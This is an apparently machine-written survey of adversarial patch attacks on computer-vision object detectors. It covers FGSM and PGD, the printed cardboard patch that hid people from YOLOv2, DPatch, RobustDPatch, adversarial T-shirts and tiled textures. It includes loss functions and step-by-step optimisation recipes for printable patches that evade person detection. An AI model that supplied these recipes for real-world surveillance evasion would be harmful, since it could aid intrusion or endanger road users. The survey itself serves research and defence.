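# Adversarial patches and evasion attacks on computer vision: attacks, toolkits and defences

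## Object detectors, evasion attacks and how they are measured

An adversarial patch is a pattern, either printed or inserted into a digital image, that makes a computer vision system misread a scene. A camera's software may fail to detect a person carrying one, and a different patch may make it report a stop sign where there is none. An optimisation program designs the patch by adjusting its pixels to maximise the system's error. Patches are one kind of *evasion attack*, a change to a model's input during use that causes a wrong output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes during training.

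Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Cars and surveillance cameras usually need an *object detector*, which locates each object in a picture. Detectors are harder to fool, but researchers have fooled them repeatedly, indoors and on the road. Researchers have also proposed many defences. The most important test of a defence is whether it still works when the attacker knows about it.

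### What a detector outputs

A detector turns an image into a list of boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) represents each box as six values, $(x_{\min}, y_{\min}, x_{\max}, y_{\max}, \ell, c)$: four coordinates, a class label such as "person", and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The detector reports only the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold the operator picks. So an attacker who wants to hide a person only has to push the confidence below that threshold, for example from 0.8 to 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5.

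Inside the network there are far more candidate boxes than objects, and several usually land on the same object. The standard measure of how well two boxes coincide is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At a shift of 50 pixels, it drops to 0.33. *Non-maximum suppression*, the usual merging step, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the process with the next remaining box. This makes an object harder to hide, because if a patch removes only the top box, a duplicate that suppression would have deleted takes its place. The patch therefore has to lower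 the scores of all the candidate boxes on the object at once.

Detectors differ in where their candidate boxes come from. A *one-stage* detector goes from pixels to boxes in a single pass. The best-known family is YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues presented in *You Only Look Once* (2015). The original version divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid, and each cell detects any object whose centre falls inside it. Each cell predicts two boxes, for a total of 98, and each box has five numbers: two for position, two for size and a confidence. The confidence is YOLO's *objectness score*, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Redmon and colleagues trained it to equal the probability of an object times the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. The cell also predicts a probability for each class, assuming an object is present, and the final score is the confidence times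 the class probability. A box with confidence 0.8 and a person probability of 0.9 scores 0.72. If a patch cuts the confidence to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18, even though the class probability is unchanged.

*Two-stage* detectors first propose regions that may contain objects, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides across a map of image features. At each position, it gives nine reference boxes, called anchors (three sizes in three shapes), an objectness score and adjusts their edges. A typical image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. Non-maximum suppression at an IoU of 0.7 then leaves about 2,000 proposals, and a second stage assigns classes to the best of these, often only 300 at inference.

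Both designs rely on suppression to remove duplicates. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that works without it. DETR uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to fill 100 slots, each with either a box and a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot. A second slot on the same object counts as an error, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, DETR scored 42.0 out of 100 for average precision, the same as a strengthened Faster R-CNN. It did better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6).

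An attacker's target depends on the detector's design. For YOLO, the natural target is the confidence score. For Faster R-CNN, it can be the objectness score in the first stage or the class score in the second. DETR has no separate objectness score, so a hiding attack must raise the "no object" probability in whichever slots would otherwise have detected the victim. The patch does not have to touch the victim in any of the three, because each position in Faster R-CNN's proposal network draws on a window up to 228 pixels across, and the original YOLO and DETR use the whole image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) cites earlier attacks that succeeded with the patch far from the object.

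### Adversarial examples and the gradients that find them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. Attackers find one using the same kind of gradient calculation that is used in training. Training computes the gradient of the *loss*, a number that measures the model's error, with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases. A single calculation gives the direction to change every pixel.

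Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up. Part of a network might compute a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Raising each value by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum grows by about 10.5, although each value moves by less than one per cent of its range. If all the weights have size 0.01, random noise of the same strength typically changes the sum by only about 0.03, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

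The attack has held up better than its explanation, which assumes that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images lie in different linear regions, with more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The gradient at the starting image is therefore useful for a short step but less reliable after that.

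The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes just one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with $+1$ and each negative entry with $-1$. For three pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), a gradient of (0.80, −0.10, 0.03) and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the result is (0.53, 0.17, 0.83). Every pixel moves by the full 0.03, however small its gradient. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) prints the formula without the sign function. That version would give (0.524, 0.197, 0.801) and move the second and third pixels by much less than the 0.03 allowed. With the sign function, one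 step at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

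where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves that set.

On the same three pixels, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and the same limit of 0.03, the first PGD step gives (0.52, 0.18, 0.82). If the gradient at this new point is (0.60, 0.20, 0.05), its second entry has changed sign. The next step then gives (0.54, 0.20, 0.84), and the projection reduces the first and third values to 0.53 and 0.83. PGD returns the second pixel to 0.20, whereas FGSM lowered it to 0.17, because lowering it stopped helping once the other pixels had moved.

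Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. PGD is therefore a sensible test of robustness as long as the gradients are informative. A defence can make them uninformative without removing the weakness, which is called *gradient masking*.

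### A faint change or a patch

Both methods need a rule about how much the image may change. The rule belongs to the *threat model*, the stated limits on what the attacker knows and may change. The traditional rule caps a *norm*, a measure of the size of the whole change. Under the maximum norm, $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A patch attack reverses the restriction. Xiang and colleagues write it as

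$$x' = x \odot r + x'' \odot (1-r)$$

where $r$ is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $x''$ is any content the attacker likes. Outside the patch nothing changes. Inside it, a pixel may go from black to white. On an image of 448 by 448 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is about 45 pixels wide.

Patches are easy to print, unlike faint changes spread across a whole image. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the change that misled a classifier was as small as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and ink, lighting and camera noise easily swamp a difference like that. Because the change also covers the whole picture, an attacker in the street would have to tint the road and the sky along with the target, and keep the tint aligned with the pixels of a moving camera. A patch is a single high-contrast object that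 the attacker can stick on. Faint changes do sometimes survive printing. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which printed adversarial images still fooled classifiers under different lighting and orientations, although the attacker in those experiments supplied the entire image.

A patch is plainly visible, so it fits poorly with NIST's description of adversarial examples as similar to the original sample. Brown and colleagues argue that visibility need not prevent an attack, because many systems run with no human checking each input and a person who notices a patch may take it for art.

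To make a patch that works in any scene, they optimised its average effect:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ rotates or scales the patch $p$ by a transformation $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$; $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. Because the images, positions and transformations vary at random, the pattern cannot depend on any one background. Brown and colleagues printed the patch as a sticker on a standard colour printer. A classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker also fooled a phone app that had not been used to design the patch, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

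Attacks that worked on classifiers did not carry over to detectors. *DPatch* (2018) reports that patches designed for classifiers failed to fool Faster R-CNN because it considers about 20,000 candidate regions, far more than a patch can affect. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives two further reasons: an attack must mislead the detector about whether an object exists as well as about its label, and it must keep doing so across frames as the distance and angle change. Attackers have responded by building their loss functions from the detector's scores.

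### What the attacker wants and knows

A *hiding attack* makes a detector miss a real object, while an *appearing attack* makes it report an object that is not there. Hiding has the simpler condition because, as Zhao and colleagues set it out, either the box confidence or the class probability must fall below its threshold, whereas a false object is reported only if both exceed their thresholds. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) also lists miscategorisation, in which the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong class.

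The threat model for a patch attack also has to specify the number, size, shape and position of the patches. Xiang and colleagues distinguish patches over the victim object, close to it and far from it, since not every attacker can attach something to the victim. They also rule out patches that cover the whole object, because neither a person nor a detector could find a completely hidden object.

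A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In NIST's definition, a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a *black-box* attacker has little or none and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients and run PGD directly. An attacker without them must estimate gradients from many queries, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call *transfer*. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks the right test of the worst case.

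An *adaptive attacker* knows both the model and the defence, and designs the attack to beat them. A high score against attacks designed without knowledge of the defence does not show that the defence would withstand an adaptive attacker.

### Scoring detectors and attacks

A reported box counts as correct if its label matches that of a real object and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. *Precision* is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold, and lowering it usually raises recall and lowers precision. *Average precision* (AP) removes that dependence by ranking all the boxes by confidence. Each real object is assigned the precision of the ranking down to the box that correctly detects it, or zero if the detector never finds it, and AP is the average of these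 values. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which benchmarks smooth in slightly different ways.

Suppose a test set contains four people and the detector reports five boxes.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 | 3 of 4 |

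The three correct boxes contribute 1, 1 and 0.75, and the person the detector missed contributes 0. The average is 0.6875, or an AP of 68.8 on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

Now all four people put on a patch, but it works for only one of them. The top box's score falls from 0.95 to 0.30 and nothing else changes. The correct boxes now contribute 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and AP drops modestly to 56.7, but a camera with its threshold at 0.5 no longer detects this person. AP can understate a hiding attack because it still counts correct boxes that a system in use would discard.

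AP also depends on the IoU threshold. AP@0.5 counts a detection as correct if its box's IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, while COCO's main AP figure averages over 0.5 and several stricter thresholds. One DETR model scores 42.0 on COCO's main measure and 62.4 on AP@0.5, so AP figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same measure.

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. For classifiers under a norm limit, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define it in effect as

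$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\neq y\ \wedge\ \|x_{\mathrm{adv}}-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\big)$$

where $D$ is the test set, $f$ the model's prediction, $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the attacked input, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. They warn that the figure is highly sensitive to $\varepsilon$: an attack may do well at one limit and poorly at another. For a printed patch, size, distance, angle and light play a similar part. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of up to 92.4%, but in varied outdoor settings they put the rate at over 60% for YOLOv3 and 78% for Faster R-CNN.

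The choice of denominator can change the ASR considerably. In the example with four people and a threshold of 0.5, the detector found three people before the patch and two after it. Counting only the three it originally found, the attack hid one, for an ASR of 33%. Counting all four, including the person the detector never found, two were missed with the patches on, for an ASR of 50%. The formula from Cinà and colleagues uses the second method, since it includes inputs that the model already got wrong.

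## The printed patch that hid people from YOLOv2

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) showed in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that a square of printed cardboard about 40 centimetres wide could hide the person holding it from the YOLOv2 detector. Most of the patch research described below dates from 2017 to 2023 and the detectors are old, but newer attacks still use much the same method.

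### Expectation over transformations

The attack developed from the toaster sticker that Brown and colleagues made in 2017. They optimised the sticker against five classifiers at once, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a black-box test, they made a patch using four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth. They pasted each patch at random positions into 400 images and compared it with an ordinary picture of a toaster. The picture was much less effective at getting the images classified as toasters, so the sticker's effect doesn't come only from looking like one.

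They explained that a classifier has to give one label to a photograph containing several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to label the patch "toaster" and detect the other objects as usual. This prediction held for their own sticker, which failed against Faster R-CNN in the *DPatch* tests, but not for patches in general, because a patch optimised against a detector can affect objects all over the image.

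The sticker survived printing because of a technique called *expectation over transformations*, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. An adversarial example optimised for one exact view usually stops working when the camera moves, which is why Brown and colleagues averaged over random views. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker draws a small random sample and averages the gradients:

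$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(A(p,x,t))\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_p L\big(A(p,x_i,t_i)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x_i$ an image, $t_i$ a random transformation, $A$ the pasting operator, $L$ the attacker's loss and $B$ the number of samples.

Suppose that lightening one pixel lowers a person's score by 0.10 when the patch is upright, but raises it by 0.04 when the patch tilts left and by 0.09 when it tilts right. The score rises by an average of 0.01 across the three views, so the optimiser leaves the pixel dark. After thousands of steps, the pattern works tolerably in most views.

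The gradient must also pass back through each simulated transformation to the original patch, so every transformation must be differentiable. If a pixel in the rotated patch blends 70% of one original pixel with 30% of its neighbour, a gradient of 0.5 at the rotated pixel becomes 0.35 and 0.15 at the two originals.

A printed patch should work on a real camera if the camera's view of it resembles the random views used in the optimisation, and there is no reason to expect it to work otherwise. Brown and colleagues varied position, size and rotation, and advised anyone printing their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical. They did not restrict it to colours a printer can reproduce, which they thought might explain why it worked less well on a phone app.

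### The attack step by step

Earlier attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which are all red octagons at the side of a road. People vary in clothing, size and pose, and have no flat panel where a patch always fits. Thys and colleagues therefore optimised the patch over photographs of many different people instead of transforming a picture of one target. They used the INRIA dataset, which shows pedestrians at full length in street photographs, rather than the larger COCO dataset, because COCO labels even a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place to put a patch.

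The patch starts as random noise. The optimisation then runs as follows.

1. Run YOLOv2 on the original photographs and keep its boxes around people.
2. Rotate the current patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescale it, add noise, change its brightness and contrast at random, and paste it at the centre of each box.
3. Run YOLOv2 on the patched photographs and take the highest objectness score.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch pixels, keeping the detector's weights fixed.
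5. Adjust the pixels with Adam, a standard optimiser, and return to step 2.

The detector supplies the boxes in step 1, so the attacker needs no hand-labelled data and can use any footage, including footage of the place they want to enter. Thys and colleagues expected a patch made from that footage to work better there than a general one.

YOLOv2 reduces an image by a factor of 32 in each direction. A 416 by 416 pixel input becomes a 13 by 13 grid of 169 cells, and each cell predicts five boxes, for a total of 845. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one objectness score and one score per class, which makes 85 numbers for a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes. A person who occupies 100 by 300 pixels covers an area of about 29 cells, so roughly 146 candidate boxes are centred on that person. The patch has to bring the scores of all these boxes below the detector's threshold.

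The loss has three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{\mathrm{nps}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{tv}}+L_{\mathrm{obj}}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that Thys and colleagues chose by trial. The first term is a non-printability score,

$$L_{\mathrm{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

which adds up, over every pixel $p$ in the patch $P$, the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ that a common printer can produce. The second is the total variation,

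$$L_{\mathrm{tv}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{d_{i,j}^{\,2}+r_{i,j}^{\,2}}$$

where $d_{i,j}$ is the difference between the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the pixel below it, and $r_{i,j}$ is the difference between the same pixel and its right-hand neighbour. The sum is large when neighbouring pixels differ. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, where an unrestricted optimiser would produce fine noise. The third term does the hiding:

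$$L_{\mathrm{obj}}=\max_{k}\ p_{\mathrm{obj}}^{(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the candidate boxes and $p_{\mathrm{obj}}^{(k)}$ is the objectness score of box $k$.

A small invented example shows how the terms interact. Take a grey pixel in the top left corner of the patch with the value 0.60. The pixel below it is 0.30, the pixel to its right is 0.20, and the nearest printable grey is 0.55. The best candidate box has an objectness of 0.85, and the gradient of that score at this pixel is −0.40, so lightening the pixel would help to hide the person. Both penalties favour darkening it. The printability term has a gradient of 1, and the smoothness term has a gradient of $(0.3+0.4)/0.5=1.4$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the total is

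$$-0.40+0.01\times 1+0.1\times 1.4=-0.25$$

A plain gradient step of size 0.1 raises the pixel's value to 0.625 and lowers the objectness by about 0.01. Adam would also rescale the step according to the size of recent gradients. The other pixels each make a small contribution. With a larger $\beta$, the pixel's value would have fallen, and the patch would have been smoother and weaker.

Only the single highest box affects $L_{\mathrm{obj}}$. If a second box on the same person scores 0.80, it receives no attention until the first has fallen below it, and then the optimiser switches. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, replaced the maximum with a sum over every candidate box:

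$$L_{\mathrm{obj}}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,I}\sum_i \max\{S_i+1,\,0\}^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a raw score, positive if the detector considers an object present, $I$ is a random training image and $\theta$ is a random transformation. Boxes scoring 2.0, 0.5 and −3.0 contribute 9, 2.25 and 0. The optimiser works to lower the first two scores together, with more weight on the higher one. The third has no effect because it is already far below the threshold.

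### How well it worked

Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the hiding term: objectness alone, the probability of the class "person" alone, and the product of the two. They pasted the resulting patches into INRIA's test photographs, with the same random transformations, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still detected at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch on each person | Recall (%) |
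|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Minimises the class probability | 77.58 |
| Minimises objectness × class probability | 39.31 |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46 |

Recall without a patch is 100% by construction, because the test counts as real people only those YOLOv2 found in the clean photographs. The noise patch is a better baseline for judging the attack, since it shows that covering part of the body was enough to remove 13% of detections. Of the people still detected with the noise patch, the best patch hid about 70%, while the patch that targeted the class probability hid only about 11%.

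Lowering the class probability tends to make the detector label a person as something else. One patch, optimised to minimise the product of class probability and objectness, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector scored "teddy bear" above "person". Such a patch transfers poorly to detectors trained on other data, because they may not have that class. Minimising objectness alone avoids the problem because the objectness score isn't specific to any class.

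Objectness alone also gave the lowest average precision (AP). *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 100 to 25.5. For *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) copied the pattern from the original publication and measured an AP of 35.2 on the same test set. A new patch they made with the released code gave 37.8. The attack is reproducible, but its exact strength depends on how one runs the test.

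There is less evidence from real cameras. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. They also found that the patch was off-centre in the test photographs where the attack failed. The optimisation had always put it at the centre of the person's box. Someone evading a real camera would have to hold the patch in the right place and keep it facing the lens. The patch also transferred poorly to detectors of a quite different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

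Distance also weakens printed patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 types of patch with a phone at up to nine metres. Average precision (AP) on the people behind the patches rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away.

YOLOv2 is an easier target than its successors. When Zheng and colleagues optimised patches directly against each detector, average precision fell to 21.7 on YOLOv2 but only to 46.0 on YOLOv5 and 65.1 on YOLOv7. Newer designs can still be more vulnerable, though. DDETR, a transformer-based detector, had the lowest score of the eleven detectors tested, at 4.6. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used a different attack, which tailors a patch to each image. The transformer-based detector they tested was the hardest of three to fool, but the attack still succeeded against it on 59% of images.

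### Patches that never touch the object

A person with a card can hide only one person. *DPatch*, from 2018, put a patch in the corner of the image and made the detector miss nearly everything else. In its targeted form, the attacker invents a false answer for the detector: the image contains one object, of class $y_t$, and its box $B_t$ is exactly where the patch is. The patch then minimises the detector's error with respect to that answer:

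$$\hat P_t=\arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,B_t)\big]$$

where $s$ is the patch's position in image $x$. A patch of just 20 by 20 pixels with the false label "tv" cut Faster R-CNN's *mean average precision* (mAP, the average of AP over all classes) from 75.10 to 0.98. The choice of label made a surprising difference. With "cow" the figure was 0.38, but with "bike" it was about 25 and with "boat" 33.5. Position made almost none: a bike patch left an mAP of 25.1 in a fixed corner and 25.5 at random positions.

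These results hold only for an attacker who can feed arbitrary numbers into the network. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out that *DPatch* never restricted its pixels to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pixel could take a value of 3, which no printer can produce and no image file can store. The figures in *DPatch* are also inconsistent, since it reports an mAP of 0.00 for the untargeted attack on YOLO, but the class-by-class figures beside it average 3.4.

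Lee and Kolter's own attack, which software toolkits call RobustDPatch, makes two changes. It keeps the pixels in range, and it drops the false answer. The patch simply maximises the detector's error on the real objects, using the sign-based steps of PGD:

$$\delta := \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $h_\theta$ the detector, $J$ its training loss and $y$ the true list of objects. They compared both methods on YOLOv3, using COCO photographs of 416 by 416 pixels and counting every box with a confidence above 0.001.

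| Patch | mAP, unrestricted pixels | mAP, valid pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| *DPatch* | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The conditions were also harder for the valid patches. The unrestricted ones were always in the top left corner at 120 by 120 pixels, or 8.3% of the image, whereas the valid ones appeared anywhere, at between 80 and 120 pixels, with random rotation and brightness. On the full validation set, the single-figure result is 7.2, measured at a stricter confidence threshold at which the unpatched detector scores 40.9. Lee and Kolter describe their result as a fall from 55.4 to single figures, which compares scores from different thresholds.

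They suspect that *DPatch* weakens because its false answer contains only one box. That box belongs to a single cell of YOLO's grid, and that cell's error dominates the loss. Once the detector reports the patch as an object, the loss is low even if the detector still reports every other object, as often happened in practice. When the loss instead covers the true objects, every cell that should detect one contributes, and the loss is highest when the detector misses them all.

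Both attacks rely on the fact that each of the detector's scores depends on a wide area of the image. The detector learns to use this area in training because surroundings help predict objects, as when a road makes a car more likely. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, trace the weakness to this use of context in fast detectors, which process the whole image in one pass. They made patches that stopped YOLO from detecting one chosen category without overlapping any object of interest. When they limited the detector's use of context during training, it resisted these patches better.

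Competition between candidate boxes adds to the effect in two-stage detectors. Faster R-CNN passes only its highest-ranked candidate boxes, called proposals, to the second stage, so a patch that generates many high-scoring proposals around itself can displace those on real objects. *DPatch* mapped the detectors' proposals and found them spread across the image without the patch but clustered around the patch when it was present.

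YOLO has no such shortlist, and non-maximum suppression cannot be responsible either, because a box on a corner patch does not overlap a person elsewhere. Lee and Kolter plotted YOLOv3's confidence scores before suppression and found that most of the high-scoring boxes were already on the patch. The scores on real objects must therefore fall inside the network, which suggests that the wide windows are responsible.

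If so, the effect should weaken with distance from the patch, and it did when Lee and Kolter put a patch printed on ordinary paper in front of a webcam. The patch hid nearby objects, including moving ones, but had less influence on those further away. At the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed on those the detector was most confident about. Lee and Kolter suggest that a sign on a pavement could keep a car from detecting pedestrians and other vehicles, but a webcam demonstration without a measured success rate is weak support for that.

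### T-shirts and invisibility cloaks

Thys and colleagues hoped that a good simulation of clothing would let them print the pattern on a T-shirt. A shirt wrinkles and stretches as its wearer walks, and rotation and scaling do not cover that. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured the movement of real cloth. They printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people walking in it, and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. From the corners they fitted a *thin plate spline*, a smooth formula for how far each point of the fabric has moved:

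$$\Delta(\mathbf p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\lVert\hat{\mathbf p}_i-\mathbf p\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The point $\mathbf p$ has coordinates $(\phi,\psi)$, and the $\hat{\mathbf p}_i$ are the tracked corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or tilt the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bending around the corners. One formula gives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. During the optimisation, Xu and colleagues applied these deformations to the pattern before pasting it on.

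They also replaced the printability penalty, which they found hard to balance against the rest of the loss. They printed 960 colours on a shirt, compared each with its digital original, and fitted an equation to predict how any digital colour would print. The optimiser could then use every colour while accounting for the printer's distortion.

In their tests, an attack counted as a success on a video frame only if the detector missed the person in the patterned shirt but still found a person in ordinary clothes. For comparison, they ran the code from Thys and colleagues on their own training footage and printed the result on the same kind of shirt. The table gives success rates in percent.

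| Pattern | YOLOv2, simulated | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, simulated | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| Xu and colleagues, no cloth model | 48 | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth model | 74 | 57 | 61 | 47 |

The older method had already dropped to 24% in simulation, so printing explains little of its failure on a shirt. The cloth model added between 20 and 27 percentage points, depending on the column. The shirt still worked well only up to about 20 degrees from head-on and four metres from the camera, and its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. The success rate was 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 32% when the wearer was seated, which hid part of the pattern.

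The shirt pattern also worked poorly on detectors it wasn't made for. A pattern made for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other in only 10–13% of simulated frames. Xu and colleagues then optimised a single pattern against both, giving more weight at each stage to the detector it was fooling less. In simulation, that pattern's success rate was 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns made for each detector alone.

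Wu and colleagues published their "invisibility cloak" in the same month, with digital results that looked much more transferable. A patch optimised on YOLOv2 cut that detector's AP on people from 63.6 to 10.7, and it cut the AP of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. A plain grey rectangle cut the same Faster R-CNN's AP to 50.0, so more than half of the apparent transfer came from covering the person up. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. One Faster R-CNN patch left YOLOv3 with an AP of 57.6, compared with 65.6 for plain grey.

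Wu and colleagues photographed people holding posters of the learned patches at 15 locations. The patches did worse than in simulation but better than controls such as a crop from a Seurat painting that resembles the YOLOv2 patch. The YOLOv2 patch performed poorly upside down, so the detector was responding to that particular pattern and not to any similarly busy picture. To find out why the posters were less effective than in simulation, they put paper patches on small printed photographs of people and photographed them again. These "paper dolls" did only slightly better than the posters. Since the paper copies were faithful, Wu and colleagues attributed most of the loss to the camera's pixelation, compression and image processing.

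The YOLOv2 pattern, printed on sweatshirts, hid the wearer in about half the photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, the detector that posters had fooled most easily, was quite resistant to the sweatshirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a patterned sweatshirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training data than a poster does.

The two groups disagree about whether simulating cloth helps. Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines but got worse patches, which they blamed on a harder optimisation. They used random crumpling, whereas Xu and colleagues used deformations measured from video. That may account for the difference, but neither group tested both kinds of deformation under the same conditions.

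### Textures that work from any side

A single patch on the chest does not work when the camera is behind or beside the wearer, and even from a moderate angle the camera captures only part of it. Hu and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem and showed that covering a garment with copies of the patch does not solve it. The patch from Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 35.2 when the whole square was visible. When Hu and colleagues tiled that patch and cut out random squares of the same size, which usually contained pieces of several copies, AP rose to 82.7, not far below the 96.3 they measured for random colours.

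Their solution, a method called TC-EGA, produces a texture in which every piece works as a patch. It has two stages. The first trains a *generator*, a network that turns random numbers into an image, to produce images that lower the detector's confidence. The generator consists entirely of convolutions, which apply the same operation at every position. A larger grid of random numbers therefore gives a larger sheet of texture, and squares cut from anywhere in the sheet have the same statistical properties. An extra term in the loss makes different random inputs produce different patches.

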